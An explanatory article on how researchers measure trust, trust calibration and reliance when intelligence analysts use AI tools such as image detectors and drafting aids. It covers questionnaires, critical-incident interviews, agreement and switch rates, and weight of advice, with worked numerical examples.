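# Measuring trust calibration and reliance in studies of intelligence analysts

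## What a reliance study measures in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts turn collected material, such as agents' reports, satellite images, intercepted messages and news, into assessments that officials and military commanders use. Software now does part of this work by finding objects in images, sorting incoming material and, more recently, drafting text. A reliance study examines what analysts do with that output, especially whether they follow it when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. Some studies are experiments with prepared cases. In others, researchers watch people at their ordinary work or interview them about it. Most of the concepts come from research on automation and on how people take advice, and they only partly fit intelligence work.

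### The analyst's day and the tools in it

Intelligence analysts spend much of the day reading. In the CIA's *A Day in the Life of a Science, Technology, and Weapons Analyst*, an aerospace engineer says she starts most mornings with the overnight intelligence reporting, which guides the rest of her day. She may spend the whole day on data about a single event, or on turning her analysis into a briefing or paper. A cyber threat analyst profiled in the same series describes spending mornings reading and updating earlier assessments, then writing products and briefing colleagues and policymakers. According to a CIA brochure, analysts have to work out what is happening, why, what might come next and what it means for United States interests. The engineer, who was used to hard numbers, found it a challenge to also make judgments from intelligence that "isn't always clear or validated".

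The best-documented machine output in this work is the detected object, a box or label that software places on something in an image. Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps for the United States government, told a congressional subcommittee that the agency's Maven platform produces millions of detections and has over 30,000 active users (Markham 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). Military commands report that Maven has cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Markham added that tools for change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. The agency's director confirmed that analysts use such detections to triage imagery, and expected the volume of incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp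 2026, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*). These figures concern use, speed or volume. Neither official gave a number for how often users accept a wrong detection or reject a right one.

Triage of other material is less advanced, at least in public. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports on a September conference panel with David Imbordino, who heads cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. He said the agency was still looking at AI triage, and he expected that analysts would soon evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks it can take now. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), summarises the group's April 2026 conference, where two recently retired CIA executives spoke of automated triage and semantic search (search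 by meaning instead of exact words).

The use of AI for drafting is newer still. At the same conference, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced a plan to give analysts AI "coworkers" in the coming years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these are meant to help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis. Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. SCSP calls that report "AI-assisted", while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved.

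When an analyst works on a machine-drafted report, a researcher can measure reliance by recording the analyst's decisions to keep or change the machine's text. If no analyst works on it, only the reader can rely on the machine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) already issues products of this second kind. Freedberg (2025) reported that the agency puts a "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) template around them so that commanders and the President know that no human worked on them. A study of reliance on those products would have to recruit the commanders who read them.

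### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a tool will help under uncertainty, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the tool's advice. "Advice" here means any output that bears on the judgment, such as a label, a probability, a ranking or a draft. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who decide with help from AI, makes the same distinction. Some researchers, however, call the behaviour "demonstrated trust", so readers should check whether a finding about trust came from a questionnaire or from a record of decisions.

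Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a tool matches the tool's actual reliability. Appropriate reliance means following the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers therefore can't judge whether an analyst's level of trust or reliance is good or bad without knowing how reliable the tool is.

An invented case shows how the four ideas differ. A detector labels vehicles in satellite images as either missile launchers or ordinary trucks, and it labels 80 of 100 images correctly. Ruth thinks poorly of the detector and would say so on a questionnaire, but her report is due in forty minutes, so she accepts all 100 labels. Owen likes the detector and recommends it to colleagues, but he still opens every image to check the label. He keeps 77 of the 80 correct labels and overturns 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Owen trusts the detector more, but Ruth relies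 on it more, following 100 labels to his 79. Owen finishes with 95 correct answers and Ruth with 80, because she accepted all 20 wrong labels.

Calibrated trust alone would not have been enough for Petra to do well. Suppose she correctly believes that the detector is right four times in five, but cannot tell a good label from a bad one. Of 100 labels, if she accepts four in five at random, she will on average follow 64 correct labels and 16 wrong ones, and overturn 4 wrong ones. That gives her 68 correct answers, fewer than the 80 Ruth got by accepting everything. An analyst's trust can therefore match a detector's average accuracy without her relying on it appropriately, which depends on whether each individual label is right.

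Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores cannot stand in for measurements of appropriate reliance. A person may trust a system highly because it happens to agree with them, or distrust one they have to use. Trust is still worth measuring. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British government's defence research laboratory, treats trust as crucial to how analysts use AI and warns of costly systems abandoned because nobody trusted them. Trust therefore affects whether analysts use a tool at all, but a study has to examine their decisions to find out whether they use it well.

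### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is over-reliance on a tool, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on the tool's wrong advice. For example, a detector labels a fuel truck as a launcher, and the analyst reports a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the tool failed to flag it. For example, the detector doesn't mark a launcher under netting, and the analyst never searches that part of the image.

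Commission and omission errors require different test material. Commission errors can appear whenever some of the tool's advice is wrong. Omission errors can appear only if the images contain targets that the tool missed and participants are free to report things it did not mark. An experiment that shows participants one labelled vehicle at a time and asks whether the label is correct cannot measure omission errors, so a good result does not show whether participants would find a launcher under netting that the tool had missed.

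Outside an experiment, reliance errors are hard to tell apart from other failures. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) analysed 30 incidents in which intelligence professionals, with careers across the American military and intelligence agencies, had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. One professional could not tell whether the AI had missed an item or had flagged it and a human had disregarded the flag. An item may be absent from the final product because the tool missed it, because an analyst wrongly rejected good advice, or because an analyst saw the item and sensibly held it back until it met the criteria for action. Distinguishing these explanations requires a record of what the tool displayed and what the analyst did next.

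Algorithm aversion is rejecting a tool's advice although the tool is known to be at least as good as the alternative. A single rejection of correct advice is under-reliance in that case, but the analyst may have a good reason for it. For example, an analyst who has never seen a tool's record has little basis for deferring to it. To establish aversion, a researcher has to show that the tool performs at least as well as the analyst would alone, that the analyst had been told this or could have learned it, and that the analyst still kept rejecting the tool's advice.

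### Judge, advisor and the two-stage protocol

Most experiments on reliance use what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which an advisor offers an opinion but has no vote, and a judge makes the decision and is responsible for it. In the studies discussed here, the judge is a person and the advisor is software.

Reliance studies usually use a two-stage protocol. The participant studies the case and answers alone, then sees the advice and keeps or changes that answer. For each case, the researcher records the first answer, the advice and the final answer, along with the correct answer if there is one. Raees and Papangelis found this sequential form in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, and the concurrent form, in which the advice is on the screen from the start, in 4 (some studies used both).

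Researchers need the analyst's initial answer to distinguish reliance on the advice from mere agreement with it. If an analyst calls a vehicle a launcher and the detector's label also reads "launcher", she might have given that answer without help. If she first called it a truck and changed her answer after seeing the label, the label probably caused the change. People also change their minds on a second look, so a careful design includes some cases in which they get a second look without the advice. Researchers then compute how often people switch to the advice, how far a numerical estimate moves toward it, and how often the change improves the answer.

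Two-stage experiments lose some realism by asking people for an answer before showing them advice. An analyst who opens an image in a system like Maven may well find the boxes already drawn, and one who receives a machine-written draft has no independent draft to compare it with. Answering first may also make people examine the evidence more closely, or defend their answer more stubbornly, than they would at work. These experiments therefore measure how people respond to advice once they hold a view, which only approximates the job when a tool's output arrives first. The findings also call for caution because 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and the subject areas the review counts are education, business, and leisure, sports and the arts.

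### What makes analysis a hard case

Dstl distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as where enemy tanks are, has a definite answer that new information can supply. A mystery, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time, has no answer to look up, so the analyst can only predict. The definition of appropriate reliance suits puzzles. The honest answer to a mystery is a probability, and a single probability is hard to mark as right or wrong. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 30 percent, sees a tool's figure of 60 percent and settles on 45. She has relied on the tool to some degree, but a coup would not show whether she should have, because all three figures allowed for one.

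Even when the true answer can be established, it may come late. One of Dorton's participants was on a team that took a month or longer to establish it. By then, other people had "latched on to the AI output", and the team had to tell them to inform their bosses of the mistake. In another incident, outside analysts reported that an AI output must have been inaccurate, but it later proved accurate. A researcher who scored reliance on the day of that report would have marked the people who believed the tool as over-reliant. The tool's reliability can be just as uncertain. One participant who had seen a training set being made said that its annotators had no ground truth (independently established correct answers) and could not enter "I don't know". A reliability figure computed from such labels is a poor standard for judging whether people trust the tool too much or too little.

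Intelligence analysts also have to consider deception. When American agencies were first adopting generative AI, Fortune (2024) reported that officials knew it was poorly suited to a trade "steeped in deception". According to SCSP's summary, speakers at the 2026 conference described automation bias as a tendency to trust an AI's confident but possibly poisoned output. A measured accuracy of 95 percent holds for cases that resemble the test cases, and an adversary who builds decoys or plants false reports is trying to make the next case different. It can therefore be prudent for analysts to check a tool with an excellent record, even though the same behavior in a loan office would look like algorithm aversion.

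Colleagues and supervisors usually review an assessment before it is issued, and each of them may be relying on the tool, on the analyst who used it, or on both. Dorton counted 27 instances in which other people's conduct affected a participant's trust in an AI system: 17 before its use (who had built it, who had labelled the data), 7 during use and 3 afterwards. In two of them, participants lost trust because colleagues had come to depend on the AI and could no longer recognise its errors. The counts come from incidents that participants recalled, nearly always one each, so they do not show how common each problem is, and Dorton concedes that some of the interactions may not concern trust. The incidents are still relevant to what a study should record. A reviewer may catch an error that the analyst accepted, or may let it through in the belief that the analyst had checked, and a score for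 the analyst alone does not show which of these happens at an agency.

Difficulties of this sort have made Dstl sceptical of controlled measurement. Its staff tried it and found it less helpful than they had hoped, partly because few military personnel are free to take part. They came to favour trials in real settings, with interviews and repeated feedback from users. They also argue that when the right answer is unknowable, an analyst sometimes has only intuition to rely on. That argument is strongest for mysteries. For a label on a vehicle in an image, someone can often establish what the vehicle was, and a two-stage experiment can then run much as it would in any other field.

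## Asking analysts about their trust

Researchers can ask analysts to rate their trust in a tool, recall an event that changed it, or estimate how often the tool is right. Ratings allow comparisons between people or between versions of a tool, and recalled events help explain why trust rose or fell. Only an estimate is in the same unit as the tool's accuracy, so researchers can subtract one from the other to measure how much an analyst overestimates or underestimates that accuracy.

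### Rating scales

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. By far the most common questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements, such as "the system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues regarded distrust as the low end of trust, which implies a single score. To calculate it, researchers reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Other researchers don't reverse the answers and report separate scores for trust and distrust.

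A single score can make two different people look alike. Suppose Hana gives 6 to every trust statement and 4 to every distrust statement, while Joel gives 5 to every trust statement and averages 2.6 on the distrust statements. Both get a single score of 5.2, yet Hana both trusts and distrusts the detector more than Joel does. She may think it is excellent on ordinary images but suspect that an adversary has learned to fool it, which her supervisor would want to know.

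Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and visibly failed in the other, where the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. If trust and distrust were one dimension, the answers to all 12 statements should rise and fall together once the distrust answers are reverse-scored, but they did so only loosely. A model with one dimension scored .887 on an index of fit for which researchers usually want at least .95. A model with separate dimensions scored .952, although it missed the usual standard on another index. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, where perfect opposites would give −1. Part of the separation may come from the wording, since people do not always answer negative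 statements as consistently as positive ones. Researchers can still report both scores without asking analysts any extra questions.

Scharowski and colleagues cite another estimate, that more than half of publications change the wording of the trust questionnaires they borrow, and few check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Some researchers write a single question of their own, which makes their results hard to compare with other studies. But a working analyst is unlikely to answer the Jian scale's 12 statements after every image. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies that tried to bring users' trust into line with a system's abilities, and found the Jian scale in 16 of them. They prefer validated scales but accept a single question where a long questionnaire would disrupt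 demanding work.

A more serious weakness is that a rating has no unit, so nobody can say whether 5.2 out of 7 is too much trust in a detector that is right 75 percent of the time. Wischnewski and colleagues found that studies usually address this by comparing ratings of a more reliable and a less reliable tool and checking that people rate the better one higher. They object that people could pass this test while overestimating both. Someone who rates a 90 percent accurate tool 5.8 and a 60 percent accurate tool 5.1 has ranked them correctly but may still trust the second far too much. Other studies correlate ratings with reliability as the reliability changes. That comes closer to measuring calibration, but a person whose trust swings much further than the tool's reliability can also produce a high correlation.

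### Critical-incident interviews

In a critical-incident interview, the researcher asks about a specific past event instead of a general opinion. Dorton and Harper (2021) used this method in *Trustable AI* with people who had planned, collected, analysed or acted on intelligence. They asked each participant to pick an AI tool from that work and recall an event or series of events that made them gain or lose trust in it. They then recorded which of the factors that earlier research had linked to trust appeared in each story. Their early results covered nine stories from naval intelligence.

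| Factor | Trust gained (4 stories) | Trust lost (5 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability (whether the person could understand what the tool was doing and why) | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by others | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

The stories contain details that no rating would capture. A signals-intelligence collector had learned that a tool was good at pointing to signals worth a look but poor at classifying them, and had arranged the work accordingly. A single trust score would have combined these two judgments. Dorton and Harper also describe a junior watchstander on an aircraft carrier off Virginia who reported a dangerous aerial threat that could not have been there. The watchstander did not know that the software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The officer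 who received the report stopped trusting the watchstander and the rest of the section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain that trust. A questionnaire about the software would have missed this loss of trust between people.

The full study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), again found explainability to be a prominent factor in trust, along with the tool's performance. It drew on 30 incidents from 29 people. Dorton later reanalysed these incidents and found that in 10 of them, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the tool. Most incidents involved two or more factors, so it is hard to say which of them changed the person's mind.

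Dorton and Harper asked only for events that changed trust, so they cannot say how much each factor matters. They don't know, for example, how often a tool was just as opaque without affecting anyone's trust. With nine stories, a difference such as endorsements in two of four stories and none of the other five could easily be chance. The stories also don't show whether the change in trust was justified. Without an independent record of each tool's accuracy, an account of someone giving up on a poor tool would look the same as an account of someone giving up on an excellent one after a single day of bad results.

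The biggest gap in using interviews to study reliance is that analysts cannot report errors they never noticed, such as a wrong label they accepted. Interviews will therefore miss much of the automation bias that researchers most want to find. Good performance can be equally hard to recall as a specific event. No one in the naval stories gained trust because a tool made few errors, but Dorton and Harper suggest that people may describe a lack of errors as usefulness or reliability.

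### Estimates of the tool's accuracy

A researcher can also ask the analyst, "Of the next 100 labels from this detector, how many do you expect to be right?" If she says 90 and the detector is right 75 percent of the time, her trust is 15 points too high. If she says 60, it is 15 points too low. Researchers need to measure the detector's accuracy on enough cases. If they have checked only 20 labels and found 15 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 percent, and sampling error might explain nearly all of the 15-point gap for an analyst who said 90.

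As with Petra, a correct average can hide misplaced trust. Take 100 images, half of open ground and half of camouflaged sites. The detector labels 46 of the first 50 correctly and 29 of the second 50, which makes 75 in all. Farid expects 75 percent accuracy on every image, so his overall error is zero. But he is 17 points too low on open ground, where he will waste time rechecking good labels, and 17 points too high on camouflaged sites, where he will accept too many bad ones. To find this, the researcher asks about each kind of image separately and averages the errors without their signs, so that overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out:

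$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,|a_k-p_k|$$

Here n is the total number of items, n_k the number in group k, a_k the tool's accuracy in that group and p_k the accuracy the analyst expects there. Farid's calibration error is 17 points.

The groups can also be levels of the tool's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026, *Learning to Trust*) scored 200 online participants this way. On each of 50 trials, the participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and immediately got feedback on that judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

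The AI was right half the time for every participant, but the meaning of its confidence differed between four groups. In the standard group, the AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50 percent. With an overconfident AI, this threshold was 75 percent, and with an underconfident one it was 25 percent. In the fourth group, the AI was usually wrong when its confidence was high.

People learned quickly. In the first three groups, they judged the AI correctly on 55 to 62 percent of the first ten trials and on 86 to 88 percent of the last ten. The group with the overconfident AI accepted 62 percent of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end. The reversed group improved from 42 to 69 percent, but 44 percent of its members were still at or below 60 percent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups. Calibration error fell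 in all four groups.

Li and Steyvers show that people can learn which individual answers to trust, even when a tool misstates its confidence. Their participants had unusually good conditions for learning this because they saw the correct answer after every question. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it often is for analysts. The participants also couldn't examine the evidence themselves, as an analyst can by opening the image.

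Anyone who uses this method with an ordinary tool should ask for a percentage on each item: "How likely is it that this label is right?" Li and Steyvers asked for a yes-or-no judgment and took the share of "correct" judgments as the accuracy people expected. Suppose a detector is right 75 percent of the time and nothing distinguishes its good labels from its bad ones. An analyst will make the fewest mistakes by judging every label correct, yet the formula would give her 25 points of excess trust. The problem was small in their experiment because the confidence figures were so informative that an ideal participant could have judged whether the AI was right 97 percent of the time.

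### Stated trust and behaviour

The results described in Wischnewski and colleagues' review of 96 studies suggest that what people say about a tool is only loosely related to what they do with it. Researchers in this field often collect both self-reports and behaviour, but the review does not calculate an overall correlation between them. In one experiment, persistent faults lowered people's trust in a system but not their performance, apparently because they did extra work to make up for the faults. In another, people thought a more human-like aid was more benevolent but did not behave differently towards it.

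Reliance can also rise for reasons other than trust. Eighteen of the studies compared people's behaviour with an ideal level of reliance. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability, the researchers could count someone who handed over 18 images as trusting it too much and someone who handed over 10 as trusting it too little. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that the person who handed over 18 may simply have wanted less work.

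Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, correlated trust ratings with reliance on an AI's advice in a task about meals. When participants had to identify the source of carbohydrate, those who reported more trust followed the AI's wrong advice more often, but trust had no significant correlation with following its right advice. For the overall decision, trust did not correlate significantly with reliance on right or wrong advice. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, also note that higher reported trust does not necessarily go with better reliance.

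An overall trust rating gives one number per person, so at best it predicts how many labels an analyst will accept, not which ones. Asking about trust closer to each decision may work better. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. The paper instead proposes asking people to rate their trust after each problem and relating that rating to whether they accept the AI's advice the next time they disagree with it. Because people give the rating before that decision, they cannot have inferred it from the decision.

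Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, also plan to question people repeatedly, pausing a sorting game after every 20 pieces. Players choose what share of the sorting to give to a robot that can finish 20, 50 or 80 percent of it in time. This lets researchers compare trust, reliance and capability on similar scales. But the robot never sorts a piece wrongly, so researchers cannot use the game to test whether players would notice a wrong answer.

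Both designs suit studies of analysts, but small groups give imprecise estimates. With 20 analysts, an observed correlation of .3 between trust and reliance is compatible with a true value from about −.16 to .66. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which included subjective measures as well as records of behaviour, and a study of analysts should include both.

### Predicting adoption and noticing change

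An overall rating is better suited to an overall decision, such as whether to use a tool at all. Like Dstl, MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the American government, considers trust critical to adoption. It argues that people will work around or refuse a tool they do not trust, however well it performs. Its evidence includes Dorton and Harper's interviews, so the claim rests partly on what participants remembered. In a separate guide for developers, MITRE (2024) quotes one of the interviewees, who spent hours a day combing through reports, struggled to find relevant information and so used the tool less. MITRE's interpretation is that poor usability kept the user from regaining trust, but the effort alone could also explain why they used the tool less.

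A stronger test would collect ratings before a tool's release and log who was still using it six months later. This only works if analysts are free to stop using the tool. An all-source analyst told Dorton and Harper that being unable to use a certain tool would mean mission failure, and someone in that position will keep using it whatever rating she gives it. When a tool is compulsory, a low rating is more useful as a reason to look for workarounds, and asking analysts an open question about what they dislike will help to find them.

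Ratings can also show whether users have noticed a change in a tool. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, whether the AI performed well or failed accounted for 45 percent of the variation in trust scores. Those failures were blatant. Analysts will find it much harder to notice when a detector starts to miss one more launcher in fifty. Ratings also depend on a tool's past performance. One study in the 96-study review found that people considered a system less reliable after it had fallen from perfect to 80 percent than when it had been at 80 percent throughout. An agency that gives its analysts the same scale before and after each update should therefore compare the scores with the tool's measured accuracy. If accuracy has dropped and the ratings have not changed, the analysts have probably not noticed.

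## Recording agreement, switching and weight of advice

Unlike trust ratings, counts of decisions have a unit, but the same decisions can produce very different figures depending on what the researcher counts. Suppose Nadia judges whether each of 100 satellite images shows a missile launcher, then sees a detector's answer and gives her final one. Her first answers match the detector's on 66 images. She keeps all 66 and switches to the detector's answer on 15 of the other 34.

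| Nadia's first answer | Final answer matches the detector | Final answer differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the detector's | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Different from the detector's | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

### Agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice:

$$\text{agreement rate}=\frac{\text{final answers that match the advice}}{\text{all final answers}}=\frac{81}{100}=81\%$$

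The agreement rate requires only the advice and the final answer, so a researcher can often compute it from the logs of a working system. Nadia's initial answers, given before she saw any advice, already matched it 66 percent of the time, so her final agreement rate of 81 percent makes her look more reliant on the advice than she was.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, make this objection to agreement measures in general. In four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, they found agreement with the AI as high as 81 percent, while the AI's influence on decisions varied widely. They propose measuring the AI's agreement with both the first and the final answers, then subtracting the first figure from the second. The simplest version of this measure gives Nadia 15 points.

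Agreement can even rise when nobody is paying attention to the tool. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that if a judge and an advisor decide independently, their agreement rate rises in a straight line with the advisor's accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, if the analyst is right with probability p and the tool with probability q, they agree with probability

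$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

If an analyst and a tool are each right 80 percent of the time, they agree on 68 percent of the images. An update that makes the tool 95 percent accurate raises agreement to 77 percent, and an agency could mistake the extra nine points for growing reliance. Rare targets inflate agreement further. If analyst and tool each answer "no" on 95 percent of images, they will agree on about 90 percent of them even if their "yes" answers fall at random.

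High agreement rates can also hide large differences in how often people switch their answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AI systems. When the systems all gave the same answer, average agreement was 97 percent in one comparison and 91 percent in another. But when participants initially disagreed with that answer, they switched 84 percent of the time in the first comparison and 56 percent in the second.

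### Switch rate and its denominator

The switch rate leaves out the cases in which the person already agreed with the tool:

$$\text{switch rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the advised answer}}{\text{initial disagreements}}=\frac{15}{34}=44\%$$

Computing it requires a two-stage protocol. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses this formula. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reason for the denominator, which is that nobody can tell whether the decision-maker followed the human or the AI when both recommend the same thing.

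Other researchers divide by all trials, which turns Nadia's 44 percent into 15 percent. Readers cannot tell from the measure's name which denominator was used. Campagner and colleagues apply "switch fraction" to both versions in the same paper. They also use "switch rate" for a third quantity, which counts every change of answer, including changes to something the AI did not recommend. The difference can matter when there are more than two possible answers. If an analyst first says "truck" and changes to "bus" after the tool recommends "launcher", only the third quantity counts the change.

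The choice of denominator can change a comparison between people. Suppose Tomas judges the same 100 images, disagrees with the detector on 60 and switches on 15. His switching rate is 15 percent of all trials, the same as Nadia's, but only 25 percent of disagreements, compared with her 44 percent. He therefore switches much less readily when he disagrees with the detector. The all-trials rate combines how often people disagree with the tool and how often they then switch. It is useful to a manager who wants to know how many final answers the tool changes, but it's a poor measure of an analyst's readiness to follow advice.

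Campagner and colleagues object that dividing by disagreements makes the estimate less precise because it uses fewer cases. Nadia's 44 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 61, while her 15 percent has one of about 9 to 23. The second interval is narrower mainly because the percentage is smaller, and it is wider in proportion to the estimate. The 66 images on which she agreed with the detector give no information about how she handles disagreement, so the researcher needs more disagreements to get a more precise answer.

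A study's design can alter the denominator too. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants advice only when it differed from their first answer, because none of ten students in a preliminary study had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but a researcher who then divides by "recommendations given" is dividing by the number of disagreements. Participants also learn that any advice they see will contradict their answer, and that seeing none means the advice agreed with them. Whatever the design, a study that reports all three counts (for Nadia, 15, 34 and 100) lets readers calculate the rate they need.

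Even with the right denominator, the switch rate includes some switches that would have happened without advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) asked for a second answer without giving a recommendation in 20 percent of their trials. If Nadia changed 6 percent of her answers on such trials, about 2 of her 15 switches would probably have happened anyway. The true number may be higher, because the images on which she and the detector disagree are probably harder than average.

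If participants see the advice from the start, researchers cannot record whether they switch their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance in such studies by using a control group that works without AI. Suppose 40 percent of control participants disagree with the tool's label on an image, compared with 25 percent of participants who see the label. The label has removed 15 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 38 percent.

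This method's results depend on how researchers treat cases where the whole control group already agreed with the AI. *Beyond AI advice* recorded an acceptance rate of zero for these cases, although they cannot show whether anyone would have accepted the advice. If 4 images out of 10 were such cases and people accepted half the advice on the other 6, the average acceptance rate would be 30 percent instead of 50. Leaving out the 4 images would avoid the problem. The method also describes only groups, so it cannot show which analysts followed the tool.

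### Weight of advice

Many intelligence judgments are probabilities, and an analyst can move part of the way toward a tool's figure. Weight of advice measures how far:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a missile test at 30 percent, sees that a tool puts it at 70, and changes her estimate to 50. She has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the tool's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her estimate, and 1 means she adopted the tool's. The researcher needs all three numbers on the same scale. With yes-or-no answers, the weight can only be 0 or 1 when the analyst and the tool initially disagree, so its average across those cases is the switch rate.

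Asking for a probability is often worthwhile even when the question is yes or no, because counting switches doesn't measure how far an analyst's view moved. If her confidence that a launcher is present falls from 90 to 55 percent, her answer stays the same, but a fall from 51 to 49 percent counts as a switch.

Many studies, including *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, ignore the direction of movement. They divide the absolute change in the estimate by the absolute difference between the first estimate and the advice. An analyst who starts at 30, sees advice of 70 and moves to 10 therefore scores 0.5, the same as one who moves from 30 to 50. Keeping the signs gives her −0.5, which shows that she moved away from the advice.

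The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small changes in the final estimate change the weight a lot. An analyst who starts at 68, sees advice of 70 and ends at 75 has a weight of 3.5. If she meant to stay at 68 but accidentally moved the slider to 69, her weight would be 0.5, the same as if she had deliberately moved halfway to the advice.

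How much undefined and out-of-range weights matter depends on the task. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 0.67 percent of the weights were undefined and 2.67 percent fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers truncated the out-of-range weights, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* instead discarded its out-of-range cases, about 3 percent of the total. With so few cases, either choice is unlikely to change the average much.

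The problem was far larger in a study by Love and colleagues, who asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display by moving a slider, then showed them a recommendation and let them answer again. Of the resulting weights, 26 percent fell below 0 or above 1. The researchers attribute this mostly to imprecise mouse movements when the recommendation was close to the first answer. Truncating these weights to 0 or 1 produced peaks at those values, which suggested that people often ignored the advice or adopted it completely. The original values had almost no such peaks.

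Truncation can also bias the average upward. If someone ignores the advice but her answers vary at random, her final answers will fall on both sides of her first ones, and her positive and negative weights should roughly cancel. Truncation sets the negative weights to zero and keeps the positive ones, so she appears to have taken some advice.

An average weight of advice can mislead even when every value lies between 0 and 1. Love and colleagues explain that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who always moves three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from one who ignores it 70 percent of the time and adopts it in full the other 30. An analyst with the second pattern may be accepting the advice she considers good, or accepting advice when she is tired. A plot of each person's weights shows which pattern is present, but not the reason for it.

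Love and colleagues suggest plotting how far a person moved against how far away the advice was, and using the slope of the fitted line as the measure. Trials with close advice then have little effect on the result, and no values need truncating, but trials with distant advice dominate. Suppose an analyst ignores advice 10 points away and fully adopts advice 40 points away. Her average weight of advice is 0.5, but the fitted slope is 0.94, because the standard method counts each trial in proportion to the square of the distance.

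*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter. Its 69 participants made forecasts for a fictional city and revised them after seeing advice from a source described as the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The slope method gave these sources weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55 respectively, which put the city's AI first. Averaging each person's weights gave 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, which put it last. Changing the truncation rule or the minimum distance moved these averages by no more than 0.03. Neither ranking is secure, since the confidence intervals for the slopes overlap heavily and the differences between the averages could be chance. Still, a researcher who chose the method after seeing the results could have reported the city's AI as either the most or the least influential source.

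### Probabilities near certainty

Weight of advice also depends on the scale. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a site is active, the tool says 99 percent and she settles on 95. In percentage points she has moved 5 out of 9, a weight of 0.56. In odds, she began at 9 to 1, the tool was at 99 to 1 and she finished at 19 to 1. She roughly doubled her odds, when full adoption would have multiplied them by eleven. The usual way to measure such movements is with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement:

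$$\frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)-\ln(0.90/0.10)}{\ln(0.99/0.01)-\ln(0.90/0.10)}=\frac{2.94-2.20}{4.60-2.20}\approx 0.31$$

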